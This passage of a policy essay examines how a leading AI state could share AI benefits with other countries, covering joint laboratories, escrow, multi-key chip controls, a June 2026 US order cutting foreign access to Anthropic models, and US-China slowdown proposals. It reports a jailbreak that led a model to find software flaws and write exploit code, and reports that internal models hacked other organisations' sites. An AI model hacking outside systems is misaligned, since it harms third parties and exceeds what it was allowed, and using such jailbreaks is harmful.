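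Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones, and its leverage grows as their hospitals, banks and ministries come to depend on a foreign model. Access can be cut off, as it was for foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Money already paid and medicines already delivered largely avoid the conflict, so a state worried about reliability should want as much of its compensation as possible in these forms. But they may not replace what the state gives up. A government that expects AI to transform its economy wants continuing access to good models, and each new generation has to come from the supplier.

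Negotiators could limit the supplier's power to stop the service by agreeing on a list of permitted reasons, as the IAEA's board did for releasing fuel from its bank. They might also require the supplier to reduce access in stages, using Justen's controls on speed, number of copies and model generation. A supplier that suspected distillation could then withdraw its newest model and slow bulk use while leaving an older model running in hospitals. The recipient would lose the access most useful for building frontier AI but keep much of the service its citizens depended on.

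Six months' notice before suspension would let a country move its public services to another provider, and would remove much of the fear of a sudden cut-off. But it would also give a government caught cheating six months to collect as many answers as it could. Perhaps notice could apply only to older models, since there is less left to learn from them, while access to the latest ones is suspended immediately.

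Payment also helps protect the recipient's access. AI Frontiers points out that renting out chips brings in continuing revenue, while selling them brings in revenue only once, and the same is true of hosted models. A company with paying customers in the recipient country would have a reason to object if its own government wanted to stop the service. But governments often override such objections, and a subsidised service for a poor country would bring in too little revenue for the company to object strongly. A large, rich recipient would be better protected, but it is also more likely to have the data centres and engineers that make its access risky to the supplier.

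## Joint laboratories, shared control and escrow

A paying customer has little say when a government orders its supplier to cut off service. Some proposals would give recipient states more leverage over the deal through a vote in the institution that builds frontier AI, partial ownership of it, or control of equipment it needs to operate. Much of this is power sharing, which requires the leading state to give up more than it would by providing a stream of benefits.

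Many of these designs concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose allowing only one secure laboratory in the world to build advanced AI. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations everywhere else, and would keep AI chips and chip-making equipment from states that did not join. The laboratory would need a neutral host, perhaps Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Its first products would be scientific, such as medical treatments, because members can share a discovery at almost no extra cost.

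Under MAGIC, every member forgoes frontier AI development at home, so states that are behind are not singled out. Any state could join, but only vetted experts would do the most advanced research, so most members would own part of a laboratory they could not see into. The scientists would promise not to work on similar projects after leaving, so a country that sent its best researchers would be less able to develop frontier AI itself if the arrangement failed.

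Hausenloy and colleagues set no voting rules and leave political feasibility aside. Finke thinks a global project would need coordination that may be unprecedented. It could also become powerful relative to any single member, which gives governments a reason not to create it. Singapore could not defend the laboratory against a great power, although everyone would at least notice an attack.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a looser body, the Frontier AI Collaborative. It would be a partnership of governments and companies, partly modelled on Gavi, which finances vaccines for poor countries. The Collaborative could buy access to existing models or pay for new ones, and offer them to states that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. If it only bought access, its members would be little safer than any other customer. If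 it held its own advanced models, falling behind in the race would matter less to members, but Ho and colleagues warn that the Collaborative might then spread dangerous technology.

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. The allies would contribute money, chips, researchers and electricity. The data centres would be in the United States, protected by its security services. Members could use the models through a central service, or licensed organisations in each country could receive the weights under international inspection.

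Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions after consulting the others, because it would not risk being outvoted. The allies could object or leave, but leaving would be worth less the longer they waited, since the United States would keep the data centres and the trained models. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but after the war, as Belfield notes, the United States denied them access to the bomb. Britain had to develop its own, which it tested in 1952.

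Belfield's main model is the F-35 fighter programme, which gives its foreign partners different levels of access according to what they contribute. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air-defence system. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion, and its aircraft stayed in the United States.

### Intelsat and its shrinking American majority

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites, gave America's partners real votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built the system alone, but wanted to win a victory over the Soviet Union in world opinion and prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. European governments considered a rival system but lacked the technology.

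Votes followed each country's expected use of the system, which gave the United States about 60 per cent. The founding treaty, the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 14 kinds of important decision that needed the largest member's number of votes plus at least 12.5. With the United States at 60 votes out of 100, that meant 72.5, so the United States could block any of them but needed other members' support to pass one. If members disagreed about certain budgets, contracts or launches for 60 days, the number of extra votes required fell to 8.5. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that many, enough to pass these decisions with the United States, so Europe could delay them but not block them.

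The treaty limited the votes of countries that joined later, which kept the American share above half. It also required members to negotiate permanent terms, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 per cent. Comsat, the American company that managed the system, lost that role by 1979. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) also created an assembly in which every state had one vote and substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority. By 1996, according to GAO, Comsat's share was 19 per cent, still the largest of any member.

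The United States promised to renegotiate its majority and then gave it up. This promise was unusually easy to keep because all the parties expected the American technical lead to shrink, and the United States mainly wanted speed and control over the early choices. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its lead in AI is likely to grow.

Votes in Intelsat also gave Europe no control over rockets, which only the United States could supply in the West. In 1974 the United States launched a Franco-German communications satellite only on condition that its owners not use it commercially. Europe then built its own rocket, Ariane.

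### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) draws on this history to propose a project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other founders together 15 per cent. Countries and companies could buy another 23 per cent. The last 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", including non-members.

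A non-member would stay in good standing by not attacking members and by not training models above 10²⁷ operations without permission. That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. In return it would get restricted access to models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

Half of the 10 per cent would be divided equally among countries and the other half in proportion to population. Suppose the project earned $1 trillion a year and 190 countries qualified. A country of 10 million people would receive about $325 million a year, and one of 1.4 billion about $9 billion. The smaller country would probably be very happy with its share, but the larger one might not be if it had a serious AI programme.

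Non-members would have no vote, even on whether they were still in good standing. Major decisions would need two-thirds of members' votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Companies could buy shares but could not vote, so if they bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds. Without the rule about founders, it could then win every vote alone. The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out that rule, which would be a serious omission in a real treaty.

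The timetable is also worse for the weaker members than Intelsat's was. Forethought would give members until 2045 or five years after AGI arrives, whichever is sooner, to agree permanent terms. The United States might then be negotiating when its lead was greatest, whereas its lead was shrinking when it renegotiated Intelsat.

### Middle powers that would rather build

The Oxford Martin School's 2025 blueprint recommends that middle powers build frontier models together rather than forgo them. Relying on American or Chinese AI exposes a country to data theft, restrictions and poor terms of trade, but avoiding foreign AI leaves it behind economically and militarily. By the blueprint's count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Participating countries would share the costs and license the resulting models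 to one another.

Funding the plan would be difficult. The Oxford Martin School projects that a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion by 2028, while the European Union has committed just over €20 billion to suitable facilities. The school hopes that better methods can make up for lower spending, as they partly did for DeepSeek. The plan also depends on American companies continuing to sell chips to the partners, so the United States could obstruct it.

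Even an unfinished project would give its members something to bargain with. A government that already had researchers, data and a working cluster could ask for more in return for stopping, and could restart sooner if the promised benefits never came.

| Design | Members | Who decides | Where the compute is | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all states | Not specified | One neutral site, or a few linked laboratories | All members |
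| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments and companies | Not specified | Could remain with the companies | Poorly served countries, or states that accept its rules |
| Allied partnership | The United States, allies and companies | The United States, after consultation | The United States | Members, with the United States first |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; others can buy in | Votes by ownership, with an American majority | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | Members, and non-members that forgo frontier training |
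| Middle-power partnership | Middle powers | Member governments, with independent managers | Several shared sites in member states | Members, through licences |

### Making a promise hard to withdraw

Some safeguards could be added to almost any of these institutions. These safeguards differ in what the supplier gives up and how easily it could evade them.

**Phased steps** carry the least risk for the supplier, because it can stop if the recipient cheats. Belfield proposes funding one cluster and one model first, then deciding on the next every year or two. As with Ukraine's warheads, each side risks only one instalment at a time. This works less well when the stakes grow between instalments. A sudden advance could make breaking the deal worth more to the leading state than all the remaining steps together. A step that was reversible at first may also become irreversible as the laggard falls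 further behind.

**Escrow** means that a neutral party holds something valuable until the others have kept their promises. In a footnote, *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes a speculative version in which a state that broke the agreement would lose its deposit, perhaps to its rival. A good precedent dates from January 1981, when the Bank of England held about $8 billion of Iranian assets in an account for Algeria's central bank and released the money once Algeria confirmed that the American hostages had left Iran.

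That arrangement needed to last only a short time, and it depended on an event that nobody could dispute. A deposit under an AI agreement might have to stay in place for decades, and someone would have to judge whether, say, slower service counted as a breach. The supplier could keep the interest, so its main cost would be losing the use of the money. But a deposit deters cheating only if it is worth more than the supplier would gain by cheating, so $100 billion would not restrain a state that expected to gain trillions. If the supplier's own courts could not seize them, shares in AI companies would make a better deposit than cash, because their value should rise with the stakes.

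A supplier could also deposit a model's weights with a third party, much as software companies deposit source code to protect customers if the company goes out of business. The third party would release the weights to the recipient if the supplier cut off access without a permitted reason. The release would keep the recipient's hospitals and ministries running, but it would also hand over the capability that the bargain was meant to withhold. The stored copy would attract thieves, and it would soon be out of date unless the supplier kept adding new models.

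Ratified treaties bind a country more firmly than a president's letter. In the United States, they need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and they limit what later presidents can do. But a country can still withdraw. Finke gives the example of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted to build them.

Finke recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal, which is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. This is meant to let the signatories stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that has acquired chips and is starting to build a frontier data centre. A recipient whose engineers had left years earlier would need far longer to recover, so it should ask for more notice.

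**Data centres on recipients' soil** would make it harder for the supplier to keep everything for itself. Forethought's proposal would put half of the project's compute outside the United States. Belfield prefers to concentrate the equipment because scattered sites are less efficient and harder to protect. In one experiment he cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites.

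A foreign data centre helps its host only if the host can run it alone. If the chips need American permits, or if nobody local can repair them, the equipment is useless to the host. If the host can run the data centre alone, it could keep using existing models after a dispute. But the United States would still have its own half, which might be enough to carry on without its partners.

**Equity stakes** give recipients a payment that grows with the AI industry. The supplier gives up a share of the profits for as long as the project lasts. But owning part of a plant does not force anyone to deliver its product, as Iran found with Eurodif. The majority owner could also reduce the reported profits. Under Forethought's proposal, for example, the project would hire companies to do the development, and generous contracts with American companies could leave little for foreign shareholders.

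### Chips that need several states' consent

A more drastic safeguard would let other states stop the leading state's own AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure and a "guarantee processor" to AI chips. The processor could check how the chips are used and enforce rules, such as a limit on training. Finke describes an arrangement in which parties to an agreement hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so a state could stop the others' development by withholding its key.

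The safest version would use chips whose licences expire every few days. If soldiers seized the data centre and cut its connection, an ordinary off switch would no longer work, but these chips would stop once their licences ran out.

The parties would have to decide how many states must agree to keep the chips running. Suppose nine states hold keys, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance in a given year of withholding its key over an unrelated quarrel. If the chips need all nine keys, the chance of a stoppage that year is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent. If any six keys are enough, the chance falls below 0.1 per cent. But then the leading state needs only five partners to agree, and a laggard state with one key cannot stop the chips by itself.

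Forethought uses both approaches. Every founding government would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This protects weights in storage better than weights in use, because a chip has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the building could try to copy the model then.

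The leading state would take on an enormous risk, because foreign governments could halt computers that its companies, hospitals and perhaps armed forces relied on, and might threaten to do so in trade disputes. The equipment is unproven, and early versions may have to compromise on security. States would also have to trust the chips' design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers checking existing designs, developing a new one together, and using redundant designs. It also covers oversight of chip factories and the management of older chips that lack the equipment. A leading state that hid enough of those older chips could ignore the keys.

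### A state that no longer needs to keep its word

Most of these safeguards work because the leading state would lose something by breaking a promise. Justen warns that very advanced AI could change this by giving its owner new weapons, enormous wealth and even protection from nuclear attack. Other states might then have nothing important to withhold, and deposits, treaties and shares would do little to deter the leader from breaking its promises. If the laggard merely believes the leader might gain such an advantage, it may refuse a deal today that would benefit both. Justen leaves the problem unsolved, and Forethought lists it as a question for future work.

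The advantage may never come. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes one possible outcome in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. The ordinary safeguards would then keep much of their effectiveness. But the paper describes several other possibilities, and a state deciding whether to close its programme has to plan for those too.

Great wealth would at least make it easy for the leader to keep up the promised payments. But a promise not to coerce other countries restricts the leader more as its power grows.

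Belfield argues that a joint project would make a surprise attack harder to prepare, since a US president would have to persuade allies and companies in secret. That seems right while the United States needs their help. Once it has the models and data centres, it could act without those partners, though people inside the project might still give a warning.

The most promising response is to share control before the advantage exists. While the countries in the chip supply chain still have leverage over the United States, they could insist on keys, data centres and a share of the weights. Most laggard states lack that leverage and would have to rely on the supply-chain countries to bargain for them.

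Forethought thinks the United States might accept its plan because the country would still control the vast majority of what happens. But in that case, the plan's controls may be too weak to stop the United States later. Controls strong enough to do so would be much harder to get through Congress, especially if Congress believed that a decisive advantage was close.

Hardware controls might still be worth having even if they only delayed a breach. If the leading state needed two years to replace the controlled chips, other countries would have two years' warning. That would help a laggard that had kept its engineers and some compute and could restart its programme in time, but would be little use to one that had dismantled everything. The delay could also be shorter than planned, because advanced AI might help its owner defeat the enclosures or design new chips.

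A cautious laggard could therefore refuse to halt until the controls had passed a test. For example, the key-holders might have to shut down several large American data centres for a day while inspectors watched. The leading state would then have to make the first major concession, and it would probably demand the same test of the laggard's data centres.

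## The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners, and the order lasted 18 days. No foreign government then held a key to the company's models or had a vote on who could use them. No state had given up an AI programme in return for the models, so the United States broke no bargain of the kind that *Chips for Peace* proposes. But the order is the best evidence so far of how quickly a government can end hosted access to frontier AI, and on what authority.

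Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying system, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards passed most requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

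At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence to give any foreign national in any country access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other older models remained available.

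### The government's reasons

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider. They had found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

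Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter also cited a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. That was a reasonable fear about a system that, by Anthropic's account, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It may also explain why the order covered friendly countries. Chinese laboratories had already got round Anthropic's ban on them, so a new ban on Chinese users alone might have achieved little. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports American concern that some partners using Mythos, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too closely linked to China.

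Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. In its later tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, described the jailbreak as far more serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

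If Anthropic's tests are right, the order protected very little, because a foreign attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. But officials could hardly have known that on the first day, and a precaution lasting a few days is easier to defend than one lasting 18.

Many observers suspected another motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dawn also quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Either way, foreign customers lost a service because of a dispute they had no part in.

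### A licence requirement by letter

The Commerce Department used an *is-informed letter*, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler testified that such a letter does not need their formal agreement (S&P Global 2026). Congress had no say either. In the Tarapur dispute, by contrast, India had two years' notice and Congress voted.

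As its legal grounds, the letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown writes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

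It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights never leave the owner's servers. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

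Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible defence that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the model, but finds it weak. Under the existing rules, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's compiled code is not an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the licence requirement a week later, so the courts may never resolve the legal doubts. Those doubts did not protect foreign users in the meantime. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and Anthropic complied the same evening while objecting in public. A state that relied on a supply contract would have lost access just as fast.

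### How access came back

Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions and their employees, including foreign ones, to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

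| Date (2026) | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations; foreign partners still waiting |

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. These terms come from Lutnick's letter, as reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Anthropic says it also promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and a large allocation of compute for government testing.

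Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also refuses more harmless programming requests, so users abroad got back a slightly less useful model. Anthropic and the American government settled the terms of its return between themselves. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, so users abroad could lose access again because of something Anthropic did.

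If every day of service were worth the same, an eighteen-day interruption every year would reduce the value of a benefit-sharing offer by about 5 per cent, far less than even a modest yearly risk of a permanent cut-off would. Few organisations can have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it was available, and they still had Opus 4.8. The direct damage abroad was probably small. The alarm makes more sense as a fear of the harm a longer cut-off would do once hospitals and ministries relied on a model.

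### How allies fared

Britain spent several days asking for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who gave the request "zero chance", and reports that American officials expected any relaxation to apply globally. According to Park's *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026), South Korean agencies and companies had only just joined Project Glasswing when the order came. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been negotiating for access to Mythos. After the order, the EU had to take the matter up with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

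The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" and do not diversify (Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026)). The EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. French politicians called for more support for Mistral, the country's own AI company. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the order was "inaugurating an era" in which the United States would use its AI as a weapon against traditional allies.

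Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem, but that it should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The first two weeks support his view, since Americans lost the models too and nothing suggests that Washington wanted a concession from Europe. The partial lifting of the order on 26 June fits his view less well, because by then officials thought Mythos 5 safe enough for more than 100 American institutions, while the governments of close allies still had to wait.

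The order therefore put Britain and Canada in the same position as China, which many of their officials resented. A formal benefit-sharing agreement might have helped them, though perhaps not on the first evening, because any list of permitted reasons for suspending access would surely include a suspected security flaw. It could have helped more afterwards, by requiring the United States to show its evidence and to restore access for partners abroad at the same time as for partners at home.

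### "Trusted partners"

At the G7 summit in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, several delegations discussed a scheme under which a limited number of "trusted partners" would regain access. They discussed it mainly with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. One diplomat quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) said the partners could be countries or companies. In their joint statement, the G7 leaders asked officials to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

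The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that wider access was in the United States' own interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. He expected progress within weeks (Stargardter 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Fable 5 returned within two weeks, and Rozenshtein thinks the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Concern for the industry's reputation seems to restrain the government somewhat, at least while foreign customers have other suppliers.

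The phrase "trusted partners" already had a meaning in American policy. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose which partners would get them early. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes these events as part of a recent shift towards ad hoc government control. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

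Access to the most restricted models remained uneven after the order ended. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute did not get access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, before its release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* attributes that decision to Anthropic, which had let similar American organisations test the model. A promise from the American government alone would therefore not have prevented the exclusion. By December the institute had tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

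*From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, links the June order to earlier American nuclear policy. It argues that the United States never really shared nuclear expertise but "leased" it, and kept the right to withdraw it. The essay points to the Symington and Pressler amendments, American laws that tied aid for Pakistan to its nuclear conduct. In 1990 the United States stopped most of that aid and held back fighter aircraft that Pakistan had already paid for.

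The comparison is a little unfair to the American side, because Pakistan was building a bomb and Congress had set out the condition five years earlier. It also makes the June order look slightly better than it was, since the order had no published conditions that a foreign user could have met. The essay exaggerates when it describes the models, three days after their release, as already embedded in classrooms and laboratories. Its wider complaint, that a country cannot plan a health system or a research programme around rules that one department can rewrite by memo, is harder to dismiss.

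### Reversals in the chip rules

American rules on AI chips have been just as changeable. The Biden administration issued its tiered AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown describes the change as a policy of not enforcing the rule, which would be easier to reverse than a formal repeal. The rule would also have controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights. By dropping it, the administration gave up the legal category that came closest to fitting Fable 5, so it had to improvise a year later.

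US policy on selling chips to China changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful, in return for 25 per cent. Under a January 2026 rule, officials were to review such sales case by case instead of refusing them by default.

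Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, expressed disbelief that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would ban Britain from using the best American models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The chip sales were meant to earn money and keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware, while the June order was meant to contain a security flaw. Even so, a state weighing a long-term offer would have trouble predicting either policy from the other.

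Loosening the rules can hurt a recipient, just as tightening them can. A country that had accepted limits on its own AI development in early 2025 in exchange for better access to chips would have seen the United States abandon the tiers within months and then offer H200s to China, which had accepted no such limits.

The chip reversals took effect more slowly than the order to Anthropic. Anthropic's customers lost both models within hours, while Chinese companies that had bought H20s before April 2025 kept using them as the two governments argued about the next shipment. A customer cut off from new chips falls behind over several years as its old ones become obsolete.

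## China as a proposed recipient and as a rival supplier

Chips are also what China has most wanted from the United States. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called American export controls the biggest constraint on the country's AI development. When the two governments met to discuss AI safety in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to talk about shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about the controls. This complicates any offer to China, because chips supplied in exchange for a promise to forgo frontier AI development would also give China the means to break that promise.

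### The calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies, alarmed by their own models, called for a slowdown that would include China. In July, according to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. Both companies paused training of new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

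In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work could not keep up. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Under his three-step plan, companies would keep training models, but more slowly. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, also wanted a coordinated slowdown and asked the American government to help arrange it.

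Neither Amodei nor Altman proposed compensating China. Amodei wanted the United States to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, and to stop smuggling and the use of foreign data centres to get round the controls. He wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) restated the third step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Altman suggested a Nobel Peace Prize for Trump and Xi as a reward, according to Forlini (2026) in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*.

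China would still benefit if the United States slowed down too, because it would face a smaller risk of a disaster caused by American AI and its own developers would have more time to make their models safe. How much else it gained would depend on the kind of limit. Suppose Chinese models are three months behind and both countries agree to advance at half their present speed. The difference in ability stays the same, but Chinese developers now need six months to reach today's American level. A fixed ceiling would let China catch up, because the United States would stop when it reached the ceiling. Plan A's common ceiling would therefore suit China better than the speed limit Amodei proposed.

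### The replies from Beijing and Washington

Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering" would hamper sound global governance of AI.

Chinese commentators mostly read the proposal as an attempt to protect the American lead. Xiang Ligang, who writes on technology policy, objected that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while proposing to restrict its chips, computing power and models. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to do so while it kept going. He also said American companies had become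 nervous as Chinese models improved.

Most of these comments appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper that chose whom to quote, so they are better evidence of the official line than of Chinese opinion. A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, suggests the distrust is wider. Liu expected AI to match his own programming within a year and was unhappy about it. But he wrote that everyone should have open and cheap access to frontier AI, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) found overwhelming support for the post in China's online technology communities.

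Zhang thinks Chinese political analysts often look for a coordinated plot against China and overlook how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs. She may well be right that Amodei is sincere, but a sincere plan to make AI safer could still leave China permanently behind. As in Fearon's account of Russia before 1914, the mistrust would remain even if each side understood the other's intentions perfectly.

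President Trump rejected the idea as well. He wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its advantage over China under a moratorium. A government that describes AI as a contest with one winner will find it hard to persuade a rival that it intends to share the benefits.

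### Threatening to throttle China's progress

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept much of the Chinese objection. They argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the deal must be mutual. They think the United States should be prepared to obtain it by threatening to *throttle* AI development, meaning to slow it by force. The United States would give up this threat in return for an agreed slowdown, which is the exchange named in their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*.

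The obvious way to throttle Chinese AI is to restrict the trade in chips and equipment, along with Chinese companies' access to rented foreign computing power. Threatening these restrictions would lower the value China could expect from refusing the deal. In the numerical example of the commitment problem, the laggard expected 5 from racing and refused because the best credible offer was worth 3.85. If throttling would cut the value of racing to 3, and nothing else changed, the laggard would accept that offer, and the leading state would not have to increase it or transfer any capability.

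However, a threat helps in bargaining only if the other side believes that agreeing will end it. After the reversals over the H20 and H200 chips, Chinese officials could not be sure that a promise to stop throttling would last. A state that had slowed its own programme would also be easier to throttle later.

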